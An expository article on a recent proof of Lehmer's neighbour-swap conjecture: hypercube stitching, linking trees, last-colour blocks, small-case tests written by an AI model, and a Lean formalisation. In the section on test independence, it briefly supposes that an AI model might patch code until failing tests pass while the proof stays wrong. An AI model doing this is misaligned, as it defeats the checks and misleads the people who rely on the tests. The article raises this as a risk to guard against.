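The other eight steps are flips. The route visits B twice, first for 010010 alone and later for the other three arrangements. Both stitches include 010010, and together they remove both of its lines in the square. This causes no trouble because each stitch also gives it a new line. Two stitches may share an arrangement as long as they do not remove the same line.

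The stutters now go on as spurs. The arrangement 000011 has only one neighbour, 000101, so its spur must start there. Likewise, 110000 can only be reached from 101000. For 001100 there is a choice between 001010 and 010100. With the first of these, the full route is

001001, 000101, **000011**, 000101, 000110, 001010, **001100**, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, **110000**, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001, and back to 001001.

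The route takes 18 steps, twelve for the cycle and two for each spur. The parity count shows that every closed route of Lehmer's kind needs at least three spurs, so none can be shorter.

### Families and the lines that join them

With (4,2) one can find the stitches by inspection, but a proof for all even counts needs a rule. To get one, the preprint sorts the non-stutters into *families* according to how they end. The doubles after an arrangement's last mixed domino, if there are any, form its tail. Two arrangements belong to the same family if they have the same tail and their last mixed dominoes contain the same two colours.

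The arrangement 01331022 has the tail 22, and its last mixed domino contains 0 and 1. Every member of its family ends in 0122 or 1022, preceded by the objects 0, 1, 3 and 3 in any order. These four objects can be ordered in twelve ways, so the family has 24 members.

All members of a family have a mixed domino in the same place, just before the tail. The flip of this domino is called a *rung*, because it connects two otherwise identical halves of a hypercube, like a rung between the rails of a ladder. Any border swap in the objects before the rung can combine with it to make a stitch, which the preprint calls a *rung stitch*. For example, the border swap from 1033 to 1303 gives the stitch between 10331022 and 13031022 described earlier.

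Within a family, the problem therefore reduces to the objects before the last mixed domino. The proof needs a set of border swaps that connects all the hypercubes of this shorter row in a tree. A rung stitch removes one rung for each end of its border swap, so two of these stitches remove the same rung only if their border swaps share an arrangement. If no two swaps in the set share an arrangement, no line is removed twice within the family.

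The shorter row always has exactly two odd counts, because the last mixed domino takes one object from each of two colours. It can therefore have hypercubes of dimension 1, which caused trouble earlier, but the rung raises the dimension of each hypercube by one. The objects 0, 1, 3 and 3 form two hypercubes of dimension 1 and two of dimension 2, which become the two squares and two cubes of the family.

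### Building the linking tree

The second idea credited to Opus 5.5 is that such a set of border swaps always exists. The preprint's Lemma 18 proves this for every row of even length, however many times each colour occurs. The swaps connect all the hypercubes, including the stutters, in a tree, and no arrangement belongs to more than one swap.

The proof is by induction on the number of dominoes. With one domino, or only one colour, there is a single hypercube and nothing to connect. For a longer row, the proof divides the arrangements into compartments by the contents of the last domino. The row 0, 1, 3, 3 has four compartments, whose last dominoes contain 01, 03, 13 and 33.

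Deleting the last domino from every arrangement in a compartment leaves arrangements of a shorter row. The hypercubes of the compartment correspond exactly to those of the shorter row, which has a linking tree by the induction hypothesis. Putting the last domino back on the two arrangements joined by each swap copies this tree into the compartment.

Next, the proof connects the compartments. A swap at the last border changes the contents of the last domino, so it can serve as a bridge from one compartment to another. Suppose 0 and 1 are the lowest-numbered colours. The proof gives each compartment except 01 one bridge towards 01. Some compartments, such as 00, 11, 03 and 13, have a bridge directly to 01. The bridges from 23 and 33 both go to 03, so no compartment is more than two bridges away from 01.

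The one remaining problem is that a bridge might share an arrangement with a copied swap. In most places, choosing the order of the last domino's two objects prevents this. A border swap in the shorter row never moves that row's last object, so the same object stands in front of the last domino at both ends of the copied swap. For example, if a bridge ends at an arrangement with a 2 in front of a last domino written 30, one can write that domino as 03 in every copied swap with a 2 in front, so that none of these copies shares an arrangement with the bridge.

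This fails in two cases. Compartment 33 offers no alternative because a double has only one order. In compartment 01, both orders are already taken, because the bridges from 03 and 13 arrive with a 3 in front of the last domino, one with the order 10 and the other with 01.

Here the proof uses a *free word*, an arrangement of the shorter row that belongs to none of the swaps in that row's tree. If the end of a bridge is a free arrangement followed by the last domino, no copied swap can include it, whichever way round the domino is. The bridges have to start from free arrangements ending in a particular colour, so the lemma includes the extra condition that, for every colour in the row, at least one arrangement ending in that colour is free.

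With the added condition, each round of the induction must also prove that the longer row has its own free arrangements for the next round. The preprint checks this colour by colour. Mütze remarks about Hamiltonian paths and cycles that proving a stronger property is often easier, because more can then be assumed about the smaller cases. Here, without the free arrangements, there would be no general way to place the bridges at doubles.

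For 0, 1, 3 and 3, the resulting tree has three swaps:

| Border swap | Hypercubes it connects |
|---|---|
| 3310 and 3130 | 33-01 and 13-03 |
| 3301 and 3031 | 33-01 and 03-13 |
| 1033 and 1303 | 01-33 and 13-03 |

All six arrangements in these swaps are different. The bridges at 3310 and 3301 both begin with 33, which is free because that two-object row has only one arrangement and no swaps. Six arrangements of the full row remain free, including 1330, 0331 and 3103, which cover the three possible last colours. Putting 01 or 10 and the tail 22 back on the end turns the three swaps into three rung stitches, which join all 24 members of the family into one cycle.

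### Connecting the families

Two other kinds of stitch connect one family to another. A *descent stitch* leads from a family with a tail to one whose tail is one double shorter. For the family of 01331022, it starts at 33010122. Swapping positions 6 and 7 gives 33010212, whose last domino is mixed, so the tail 22 is gone. The stitch combines this border swap with a flip of the second domino, which gives the other two corners, 33100122 and 33100212.

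After enough descents no tail is left, so the last domino of the whole row is mixed. There is one such family for each pair of colours. *Root stitches* connect these families to the root of the tree, which is the family whose last domino contains 0 and 1. In (2,2,2), for example, swapping positions 4 and 5 takes 021120 to 021210, which changes the contents of the last domino from 02 to 01. The stitch combines this swap with a flip of the first domino. A family whose last domino contains 2 and 3 is connected to the family for 02, which is connected to the root.

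Every family except the root has exactly one stitch that leads towards the root, either a descent or a root stitch. Together with the rung stitches inside the families, these form a tree on all the hypercubes that are not stutters. As a check, H such hypercubes in F families have H − F rung stitches and F − 1 stitches that lead towards the root, for a total of H − 1, the number of links in a tree on H points.

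The example (4,2) has two families. Squares A and B have no tail and form the root family, and a rung stitch joins them. Square C has the tail 00, and a descent stitch connects it to B. With two colours, the last mixed domino has only one possible pair, so root stitches occur only with three or more colours.

### Cycles that contain every line the stitches need

With last-colour blocks, a line needed for merging might not lie on any Hamiltonian cycle. In a hypercube, however, one can choose a cycle that contains all the rungs.

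The preprint calls it a boustrophedon cycle, after the back-and-forth path of an ox ploughing a field. The arrangements of all the mixed dominoes except the last form a hypercube with half as many arrangements. The walk follows a cycle through this smaller hypercube, flipping the last mixed domino at every arrangement before moving on. The steps therefore alternate between rungs and other flips. The smaller cycle has an even number of arrangements, so the last mixed domino is back in its original order when the walk returns to the start.

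Here is such a cycle for the cube 02-12-01 in (2,2,2):

021201, 021210, 201210, 201201, 202101, 202110, 022110, 022101, and back to 021201.

The steps alternately flip the last domino and the first, starting with the last. All four rungs are on the cycle.

Cycles like this are closely related to the Gray code, a well-known way of listing bit strings that Mütze traces to a 1953 patent by Frank Gray, a physicist at Bell Labs. In the standard Gray code, one particular bit changes at every other step, so the code already contains all the rungs in one direction. Lemma 17 of the preprint shows that the cycle can also be made to pass through any single chosen line that is not a rung. To do this, one picks a smaller cycle containing the corresponding flip and begins the back-and-forth walk with the last mixed domino in the right order. In the cube above, the chosen line runs from 021210 to 201210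 and is the side of the root stitch that lies in this cube.

### Why no two stitches remove the same line

Rung stitches remove only rungs, and no two remove the same rung. Within a family, this is because no two swaps in the linking tree share an arrangement. Across families, it is because each hypercube belongs to only one family.

Descent and root stitches never remove a rung. A descent stitch flips a domino that comes before the last mixed domino in both of its hypercubes. A root stitch flips the first domino of the row, while the rungs at both ends are flips of the last domino.

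The remaining possible clashes are among the descent and root stitches. A back-and-forth cycle can include one chosen line in addition to its rungs, so it is enough to show that no hypercube meets more than one of these stitches. The preprint shows this by comparing the last mixed domino with the domino immediately before it.

- Where a descent stitch starts, the two dominoes contain the same pair of colours.
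- Where a root stitch starts, the earlier domino is a double of a colour that does not appear in the last mixed domino.
- Where either kind arrives, the two dominoes have exactly one colour in common.

A hypercube therefore cannot be the start of one of these stitches and the end of another, nor the start of both a descent and a root stitch. Two descents cannot start in the same hypercube, because each family has only one descent, and the same goes for root stitches. The colours in the two dominoes, together with the tail, determine where a descent started, and likewise for a root stitch, so two stitches of the same kind never end in the same hypercube.

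The construction must also keep a descent and a root stitch from arriving in the same cube. When a descent could move either of two colours out of the last mixed domino, it therefore moves the one with the higher number. In (2,2,2), for example, the family with tail 11 and last mixed domino 02 has its descent from 020211 to 020121, which moves the 2. If the descent moved the 0 instead, it would go from 022011 to 022101, which is in the cube 02-12-01, where a root stitch already arrives.

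The cube would then need a cycle through all the rungs that also contains two first-domino flips, one between 021210 and 201210 and the other between 022101 and 202101. No such cycle exists, because any cycle through all the rungs that flips the first domino while the last one is 10 has to flip the second domino while the last one is 01. Moving the higher-numbered colour removes the conflict by sending the descent to another cube.

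Every hypercube therefore has a cycle containing all the lines that its stitches remove, and no two stitches remove the same line. Splicing these cycles along the tree gives a single Hamiltonian cycle through the non-stutters. This argument covers every row with at least two colours, each occurring an even number of times. It needs no computer search or separately checked small cases, whereas the long proof relied on several large certificates.

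The smallest row that uses all three kinds of stitch is (2,2,2). Its nine squares and six cubes require 14 stitches: nine rung stitches, three descents and two root stitches. The descents and root stitches have ten ends, each in a different hypercube. The finished cycle has 84 steps, and spurs to the six stutters bring the route to 96. IO+ published Verhoeff's drawing of a 96-step route for this row, with six dancers in three colours, double lines for the six spurs and shading for the hypercubes.

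## The written proof for the remaining colour counts

The hypercube argument fails when one colour occurs an odd number of times, because hypercubes of dimension 1 then appear. In (2,2,1), for example, 00121 and 00211 form one. For rows with exactly one odd count, Verhoeff therefore returns to the older idea of sorting the arrangements by their last object. He uses this to prove that the non-stutters of such a row have a Hamiltonian cycle whenever the row has at least three colours.

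### Sorting by the last colour

A row of four 0s, two 1s and three 2s has colour counts (4,2,3) and 1,260 arrangements. Twelve of these are stutters, and the other 1,248 fall into three blocks according to their last colour.

| Last object | Colour counts of the other eight | Non-stutters in the block | Source of the block's cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4,2,2) | 408 | All-even theorem |
| 0 | (3,2,3) | 560 | Stachowiak's theorem |
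| 1 | (4,1,3) | 280 | Stachowiak's theorem |

Every row with one odd count follows this pattern. Removing an object of the odd colour leaves only even counts, so the all-even theorem applies. Removing an object of any other colour makes that colour's count odd too, so the rest of the row has exactly two odd counts. The rest then has no stutters, and Stachowiak's 1992 theorem provides a cycle through all its arrangements unless the rest is (2j,1,1). That happens only for the rows (2j,2,1), which need a separate construction.

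The only way from one block to another is to swap the last two objects. Joining two blocks' cycles therefore requires a step in the first cycle that becomes a step in the second when this swap is applied to the arrangements at both ends. Stachowiak's theorem guarantees a cycle but gives no control over which steps it takes. The short proof accepts any cycle in Stachowiak's blocks, whereas the long proof fixed the necessary steps in advance. It uses an arrangement that every such cycle can pass through in very few ways, and adjusts the all-even cycle to match.

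### Shifted stutters

A *shifted stutter* is a stutter with two objects of one colour added, one at each end. Their colour must differ from that of the stutter's last pair. For example, adding 0s around 110022 gives 01100220, an arrangement of (4,2,2). The stutter's equal pairs now lie across the borders between dominoes, so no border swap is possible and every available swap is a flip.

Inserting a 2 just before the last 0 gives 011002220, which belongs to the (4,2,3) block ending in 0. This arrangement has only three neighbours in its block:

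| Neighbour of 011002220 in the block ending in 0 | Matching line in the block ending in 2 |
|---|---|
| 101002220 | 011002202 to 101002202 |
| 010102220 | 011002202 to 010102202 |
| 011020220 | 011002202 to 011020202 |

The second column comes from swapping the last two objects at both ends of each line. A Hamiltonian cycle of the block must enter and leave 011002220, so it uses two of the three lines. If the cycle in the block ending in 2 contains the match for either of them, one can join the two cycles as at a stitch.

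When the final 2 is dropped, the three matching lines are flips of the first, second and third dominoes of the shifted stutter 01100220. The join therefore works if the all-even cycle can be made to contain whichever of these flips is needed.

This is possible because 01100220 has four mixed dominoes and so lies in a hypercube of dimension 4. Besides the rungs, the all-even construction allows one chosen line on each hypercube's cycle. In some hypercubes, that choice is needed for a descent or root stitch. But Verhoeff builds the corners of those stitches almost entirely from doubles, so they lie only in hypercubes with two or three mixed dominoes. In a hypercube of dimension 4 or more, the choice is still free for the flip that matches Stachowiak's cycle. All the rungs stay on the new cycle, so the stitches still work.

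For the block ending in 1, the shifted stutter is 10022001, and inserting a 2 gives 100220021. This has four neighbours in its block. The line to one of them, 100220201, cannot be used for joining, because the 2 is no longer next to the last object, so swapping the last two objects there leads to the block ending in 0 instead of the block ending in 2. A cycle uses two of the four lines, so it must use at least one of the three useful ones.

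When the all-even part has three or more colours, the two choices do not interfere, because the shifted stutters lie in different hypercubes. In a shifted stutter, the objects on either side of each border between dominoes match, so the first object and the contents of the dominoes determine the rest. Two different shifted stutters in the same hypercube would therefore have to start with the colours of the first domino in opposite orders. Following the matches along the row then shows that both contain only those two colours. With only two colours, two shifted stutters can lie in the same hypercube, as 01100110 and 10011001 do.

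The finished cycle for (4,2,3) runs through the 560 arrangements ending in 0, then 236 of those ending in 2, then the 280 ending in 1, and then the other 172 ending in 2. Including the spurs to the twelve stutters, the route takes 1,272 steps. A decorated edition of the preprint shows it as a braid across the top of every page, with one crossing for each swap.

### Rows with too few mixed dominoes

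If the all-even part has at least four colours, every shifted stutter has at least four mixed dominoes. With three colours, a shifted stutter can have four mixed dominoes if a colour that occurs at least four times is split into two groups, as the 0s are in 01100220. This leaves the rows whose all-even part is (2,2,2) or has only two colours.

If the all-even part has two colours, the odd colour occurs just once, as in (4,4,1). The shifted stutter 00011110 has only two mixed dominoes and lies in a square. Inserting the 2 gives 000111120, which has exactly two neighbours in its block, 001011120 and 000111210, so every Hamiltonian cycle of the block must use the lines to both. The line to 001011120 matches the flip of the second domino in 00011110. The cycle through the square contains all four sides, including this flip. The flip stays in the finished all-even cycle because every corner of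 a stitch has a border swap and a shifted stutter has none, so no stitch can remove it. The same argument covers all rows with two even counts of at least four and a single object of the third colour.

The rows (3,2,2) and (2,2,2,1) both have (2,2,2) as their all-even part. Every shifted stutter of (2,2,2) has three mixed dominoes, so it lies in a cube, where a root stitch may already have used up the free choice. For example, the shifted stutter 122001 lies in the cube 12-02-01, where a root stitch needs the line from 120201 to 210201. A cycle that contains this line and all the rungs can flip the second domino only while the last domino is 10, so it misses the line from 122001 to 120201, which Stachowiak's cycle may require.

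For these two rows, Verhoeff replaces the general all-even cycle with an explicit one through the 84 non-stutters of (2,2,2). In the new cycle, each of the shifted stutters 011220, 122001 and 200112 comes between the sequence with its first domino flipped and the sequence with its second domino flipped. For instance, the cycle contains the stretch 012120, 011220, 101220. It therefore already includes whichever flip Stachowiak's cycle requires.

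The explicit cycle consists of a path of 28 arrangements followed by two copies in other colours. In the first copy, every 0 becomes 1, every 1 becomes 2 and every 2 becomes 0. The second copy applies the same change to the first. The path ends at 121020, one swap from 112020, where the first copy begins. The colour change sorts the 84 non-stutters into 28 groups of three, and the path visits one member of each group. To check the cycle, a reader only has to check the 28 arrangements, the joins between the copies and the two flips at one shifted stutter.

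### A grid for the rows (2j,2,1)

In a row such as (4,2,1), the block ending in 1 is a copy of (4,1,1). By the earlier parity count, a Hamiltonian cycle in this block would need six crossings (swaps of an adjacent 1 and 2), but the block has only five.

Verhoeff avoids this problem by setting aside 000120 and 000210, the two arrangements at one crossing. This removes one even arrangement from the side where 1 comes first, reducing the surplus of even arrangements there from three to two. A cycle then needs only four crossings. Exactly four remain, so the cycle must use all of them.

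To find such a cycle, one can record each arrangement by the positions of its 2 and its 1. This gives a six-by-six grid without its diagonal, because the 2 and the 1 cannot be in the same place. Moving the 1 or the 2 past a 0 leads to the next cell in a row or column, while swapping the 1 with the 2 leads to the mirror-image cell across the diagonal. Each side of the diagonal is a triangle of 15 cells, with 14 left after the removal.

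Two back-and-forth paths cover each triangle, with their ends at the four remaining crossings. Each crossing's label is the number of 0s before the adjacent 1 and 2, and the four remaining crossings are labelled 0, 1, 2 and 4. In one triangle the paths connect crossing 0 to 1 and crossing 2 to 4. In the other they connect 1 to 2 and 4 to 0. Following paths from the two triangles alternately visits the crossings in the order 0, 1, 2, 4 and back to 0, which forms a single cycle. For larger j, each triangle has j paths arranged on the same principle.

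The remaining step is to connect this cycle, the two arrangements set aside and the block ending in 2. All three attach to the block ending in 0, a copy of (3,2,1), which has a Hamiltonian cycle by Stachowiak's theorem. This could again be any Hamiltonian cycle, but three arrangements in the block have only two neighbours each, so every such cycle must contain the steps in the first column below.

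| Required step in the block ending in 0 | Matching line after swapping the last two objects | What it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0002110 to 0001210 | 0002101 to 0001201 | The two arrangements set aside |
| 0001120 to 0010120 | 0001102 to 0010102 | The block ending in 2 |
| 2000110 to 2001010 | 2000101 to 2001001 | The rest of the block ending in 1 |

Instead of stepping directly from 0002110 to 0001210, the route goes through the two arrangements set aside, 0002101 and 0001201. In the block ending in 2, the matching line is available because 000110 has only two neighbours among the arrangements of (4,2), so the cycle worked out earlier for (4,2) contains the step from 000110 to 001010. The third matching line lies on the grid cycle, along the first row.

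The construction works for every j from 2 upwards, but fails at (2,2,1). There the block ending in 0 has colour counts (1,2,1), so it has no Hamiltonian cycle either. This is the reason for the second explicit cycle, which visits all 28 non-stutters of the row:

The cycle runs through 00211, 02011, 20011, 20101, 21001, 12001, 12010, 10210, 01210, 01120, 10120, 11020, 11200, 12100, 21100, 21010, 20110, 02110, 02101, 01201, 10201, 10021, 10012, 10102, 01102, 01012, 01021, 00121, and back to 00211.

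A spur from 00121 reaches the stutter 00112, and one from 11020 reaches 11002, so Lehmer's route for this row takes 32 steps. The two explicit cycles are the only answers written out for particular rows in the proof.

### From the cases to Lehmer's conjecture

Every row with at least two colours now belongs to one of these cases:

| Colour counts | Route through the non-stutters | Source |
|---|---|---|
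| No odd count | Cycle | All-even theorem |
| One odd count, at least three colours | Cycle | Last-colour blocks, with the grid and explicit cycles where needed |
| Two or more odd counts, at least three colours, not (2k,1,1) | Cycle | Stachowiak |
| Two colours, at least one odd count | Path only | Verhoeff's 2017 article |
| (2k,1,1) | Path only | Verhoeff's 2017 article and Stachowiak |

The first three lines prove the conjecture that Verhoeff proposed in 2017. The proof for one odd count uses the all-even theorem for a row with one object fewer, but the all-even theorem does not rely on rows with an odd count, so the reasoning is not circular.

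Proving Lehmer's original conjecture requires all five lines. In each case, adding spurs to the stutters turns the path or cycle into a route of Lehmer's kind. The rows (2k,1,1) and two-colour rows with both counts odd have no stutters, so the path alone is enough. A row of one colour has only one arrangement, so there is nothing to prove.

For (2,2,2), the closed route in Verhoeff's drawing takes 84 + 2 × 6 = 96 steps. The caption in IO+ calls the six detours unavoidable, which is correct for a route that returns to its start. Five are enough for a route that may end elsewhere. It starts at a stutter, moves to the neighbouring base, goes once round the cycle with detours to the other five stutters, and stops just before it would reach that base again, after 94 steps.

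### What the proof takes from earlier work

Much of the proof relies on Stachowiak's theorem. The theorem settles most rows with two or more odd counts. When there is one odd count, it supplies cycles for the last-colour blocks, including the block ending in 0 in the grid construction. If the theorem were false, the proof for one odd count would fail, but the all-even result would still hold.

Later literature supports the theorem for Hamiltonian paths, but Verhoeff's proof needs a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a stronger requirement. Mütze reports in a survey that Stachowiak determined which rows have a Hamiltonian path, namely those with at least two odd counts, together with some trivial cases. *Star transposition Gray codes for multiset permutations* (2021) gives the same condition. For the cycle, Verhoeff relies on two lemmas in Stachowiak's article and reports checking their hypotheses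 against the printed text.

The 2017 article contributes the use of stutters as spur tips and the result for two colours. The proof of Lehmer's own conjecture needs the two-colour paths, because a row such as (3,2) has no cycle through its non-stutters. Verhoeff describes the two-colour result as needed only to show that the list of exceptions is exact, but that is true only of the reformulated conjecture, which asks for cycles outside the exceptional families.

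Some of the methods are older too. Stachowiak had already joined cycles at pairs of matching lines, and in 2017 Verhoeff sorted arrangements by their last object. As far as Verhoeff knows, using shifted stutters to join arbitrary cycles is new, and so are the linking tree and the all-even proof built on it.

As further work, Verhoeff first suggests finding a self-contained proof for rows with exactly two odd counts. The last-colour blocks would then no longer depend on Stachowiak's theorem, which would be needed only for rows with three or more odd counts. A new proof for those rows too would remove the dependence completely. Verhoeff would also like a uniform treatment of the paths in the two exceptional families, as these paths currently come from separate constructions in the literature. Finally, he suggests preparing parts of the formal proof for Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library.

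## Tests of the construction on small cases

The written proof prescribes how to build a cycle for any colour counts it covers. The preprint comes with a Python package, nswap, which follows this construction for a few hundred small rows and compares each result with the actual neighbour-swap graph. About 5,400 lines of code build the cycles and the objects used to construct them, and about 3,800 more check the results. The AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the programs.

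### How a check works

For the row (4,2), the checking program lists all 15 arrangements and discards the three stutters. It then uses only the swap rule to determine which of the remaining twelve are neighbours. Separately, the building program forms the hypercubes, adds the stitches and returns a list of arrangements. The list passes if it contains each of the twelve exactly once and every step is a legal neighbour swap, including the step from the last arrangement back to the first.

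The building programs don't search for a cycle. A search could easily find some cycle for (4,2) even if the prescribed stitches clashed, so the tests would then be weak evidence for the proof. For two-colour rows, one check blocks every search function in the package before building the routes, to make sure that the construction doesn't depend on any of them.

Other checks cover the steps that lead up to the cycle, because a faulty step may still produce a valid cycle. For the linking tree, the program confirms that no two border swaps share an arrangement, that the swaps connect all the hypercubes without a loop, and that every colour has a free arrangement. It has done this for every row of even length up to ten objects, which gives 682 sets of colour counts when different orders of the same counts are treated as separate sets. The largest case, ten objects of ten different colours, has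 3,628,800 arrangements.

### The main run

The main run goes through the whole proof, from the colour counts to the finished cycle. It covers rows of up to 12 objects with at most 20,000 arrangements, and two-colour rows of up to 16 objects. Verhoeff reports that all 210 sets of colour counts passed.

| Odd counts | Sets tested | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | Hypercubes and stitches |
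| One | 40 | Last-colour blocks, the grid and the explicit cycles |
| Two or more | 104 | Stachowiak's construction |

Together the cycles visit 531,918 arrangements, and the run takes 4.1 seconds. The largest graph, for (4,2,2,2), has 18,840 points, which are the 18,900 arrangements minus 60 stutters.

The program also correctly identified 81 exceptional cases and did not build a cycle for them. These are two-colour rows with an odd count and rows of the form (2k,1,1). The proof establishes separately that no cycle exists in these cases; the program's output is not evidence of this.

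The 210 rows in the run cover only about 115 different problems. Some rows have the same colour counts in different orders, such as (4,2,2) and (2,2,4), and 56 are two-colour rows with even counts, although only 16 such rows exist up to this length if the order of the counts is ignored. The reordered rows are still useful tests of the program because the linking tree and the root family give a special role to the two lowest-numbered colours, so the program may build quite different cycles for (4,2,2) and (2,2,4).

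A check that needs less computation confirms that each of 778 sets of colour counts, with up to 16 objects and eight colours, belongs to exactly one case of the proof. It builds no cycles, so it can include a row of eight pairs, which has about 82 billion arrangements.

### Testing Stachowiak's theorem

The package tests Stachowiak's theorem separately. The program follows the 1992 article lemma by lemma and again checks every path and cycle against the swap rule.

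The full construction ran on 289 sets of colour counts with at least two odd counts. These include the rows of three or four colours with up to ten objects, in every order, and some families of rows with up to 16. Further tests cover the intermediate lemmas. Across all these tests, the routes visit about seven million arrangements, and one complete run takes 274 seconds.

Later surveys support the theorem only for Hamiltonian paths, so the actual cycles that the program produces are useful evidence. A misprint or missing condition in the 1992 article would probably have shown up in these tests if it affected small rows. For (2,1,1) and (4,1,1), which have no cycle according to the theorem, the package uses an exhaustive search, which confirms that there is none.

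### Which errors small cases reveal

Testing small rows is a good way to find a wrong index or colour. For example, if the program moved the wrong colour in a descent stitch, the check that allows only one descent or root stitch per hypercube would already fail at (2,2,2).

Testing small cases also reveals forgotten exceptions. For example, the grid construction fails at (2,2,1), and anyone who overlooked this would find out when testing the smallest row in the family.

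Some false lemmas also fail on small cases. For example, the lemma that shifted stutters lie in different hypercubes requires at least three colours. Without that condition, it fails for 0110 and 1001, which have only four objects each.

Opperman's merging program shows why the range of the tests is important. It is known to stop with an error on two rows, (2,2,1,1,1) with 1,260 arrangements and (3,3,3,2) with 92,400. A run with nswap's limit of 20,000 arrangements would have caught the first error and missed the second.

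Lehmer's 1965 algorithm is a stronger warning, because tests on up to seven objects would not have revealed anything wrong with it. Tests on longer rows soon become impractical, since (6,6,6) already has more than 17 million arrangements, and no number of passed tests can prove a theorem about rows of every length.

Tests on short rows are more reassuring if longer rows bring no new situations, which is mostly true of the linking tree. The argument that every colour has a free arrangement has six cases, and all six already occur among rows of four objects. Tests up to ten objects therefore go through each case many times.

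The tests cover far fewer rows in the part of the proof for a single odd count where the all-even part has four or more colours. The shortest such rows have nine objects, and there are only two, (3,2,2,2) and (2,2,2,2,1). The main run includes only the first, because the second has 22,680 arrangements. A separate check of all rows with one odd count and up to nine objects includes both. The written argument for this case is one of the simplest, though, because any shifted stutter works.

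### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Spike-1

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) announced it on 10 September, twenty days before the date on Verhoeff's preprint. It has 552 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses only 8 billion of them at a time to read and 16 billion to write, so it costs less to run than its size suggests. DeepSeek distributes it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

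According to IO+, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's job was to translate the steps of the proof into a program and check them on concrete examples. The model also worked on connecting parts of the Lean proof and helped prepare the article.

Verhoeff ran the model on Spike-1, TU/e's supercomputer for AI research. According to TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike-1 GPU Cluster*, it consists of four NVIDIA servers with a total of 32 graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out the many simultaneous calculations that large AI models need. The center suggests that projects needing only one GPU may be better off on another system. It installed the servers in early 2025. An earlier notice, TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike 1 is now open to general research*, places them in a data center in Kajaani, Finland, while the current page describes Spike-1 as hosted at TU/e.

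In IO+, Verhoeff says this computing power made the cycle of AI output, human checking and new questions fast enough to complete the proof. The article also reports that the team ran the test computations on Spike-1, which could give the impression that the tests themselves required a supercomputer.

The published tests almost certainly did not need Spike-1, and a laptop should be able to run them. The main run takes about four seconds, and the tests of Stachowiak's construction take less than five minutes. The package uses only Python's standard library, which runs on an ordinary processor and gets no benefit from Spike-1's GPUs.

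DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, takes up about 511 gigabytes on disk. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, software for running AI models, recommends at least 614 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than a normal computer has. The guide uses only two GPUs of the type in Spike-1 by moving part of the model into ordinary memory, so one of the four servers would have been enough.

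The TU/e Supercomputing Center had also just offered researchers access to open-weight models on Spike-1, in its notice *Spike-1 provides SOTA sovereign LLMs access to all TU/e researchers* (2 September 2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was not yet out, but the center said it typically supports new models from the day of their release.

Verhoeff therefore probably needed Spike-1 to run the model that wrote and revised the programs. That fits his description of the cycle, because when a test takes seconds, most of the wait is for the model's next answer, which comes sooner on a fast machine. He could presumably have paid to use the same model through DeepSeek's service, so Spike-1's advantage may have been cost or convenience. The center promises that prompts stay on its machines, but secrecy was probably not his main reason for using Spike-1, since he was already using Anthropic's models for the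 proof.

Claude Opus 5.5 is not an open-weight model, so Verhoeff could not have run it on Spike-1. He may also have used the machine to help with the large certificates in the long proof, but he does not say so.

### How independent the tests are

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote both the programs that build the cycles and the programs that check them. This matters least for the cycles themselves, because anyone can check a printed cycle without knowing who wrote the program that built it or how that program works. For (4,2,2,2), for example, another person can write a short checker that lists the arrangements, removes the stutters and tests every step. The package is public, so readers can do this themselves.

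Within nswap, the checks recompute the graphs and hypercubes instead of taking them from the building programs, so a programming error in either the checks or the programs is likely to be noticed. But the checks could miss a misunderstanding shared by both, for example if the model had misread the definition of a stutter for rows of odd length. The formulas for the numbers of arrangements and stutters offer some protection, because anyone can use them to confirm a figure such as 18,840 by hand.

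It is harder to be sure that the programs follow the written proof exactly. When a test fails, an AI model may patch the program until the test passes. If nobody corrects the proof too, it will remain wrong even though the tests pass. Verhoeff's package reduces this risk by testing the individual lemmas and labelling the main functions with the parts of the article they implement, so a reader can compare the two.

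Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, produced the proof, so the tests are not just one model checking its own work. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started from that proof and also helped prepare the published text, so it could have carried a mistake from the proof into the program or from the program into the article.

Even a faithful program tests only the construction, not the reasoning behind it. If a lemma is true but its proof has a gap, every test will still pass. Someone outside the project could test the construction more independently by programming it from the preprint alone. It would also help to plant errors in nswap and see how many its checks detect.

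## The formal proof in Lean

Lean checks the reasoning itself, so a proof in Lean covers rows of every length. The Lean version of the short proof has about 37,700 lines. It proves both Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture and Stachowiak's theorem, which the written proof takes from the literature.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular system of its kind among mathematicians, as Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

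A proof in Lean must justify every step, including the small ones an ordinary proof leaves to the reader. For example, an ordinary proof can simply state that a neighbour swap reverses one pair of objects and leaves every other pair alone, but a Lean author has to derive this from the definition of a swap, usually with *tactics*, commands that search for the missing steps. Lean turns the result into a complete chain of elementary steps and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. If a tactic or an AI model produces a faulty step, the kernel rejects it, so a reader needs to trust only the kernel.

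Authors can build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

While working on a long proof, an author can write the word "sorry" in place of a part that is still missing. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally. A theorem may look finished even though it relies on another theorem that still contains a "sorry". To rule this out, Lean has a command that lists all the axioms behind a theorem, including those behind every result it uses. A "sorry" anywhere in the chain appears in this list as an extra axiom. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a finished proof should depend on nothing beyond three standard axioms:

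- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Quot.sound*: when one groups objects by an equivalence relation, equivalent objects belong to the same group.
- *Classical.choice*: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty, even without a rule for picking it.

Ordinary mathematics uses all three axioms freely. Mathlib relies on the axiom of choice throughout, so the axiom's presence does not mean that Verhoeff's construction involves arbitrary choices.

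### Aristotle

Aristotle, a system made by the American AI company Harmonic, wrote the two main parts of the Lean proof. Its AI model searches for a proof one step at a time, and when Lean rejects a step, the model goes back and tries another approach.

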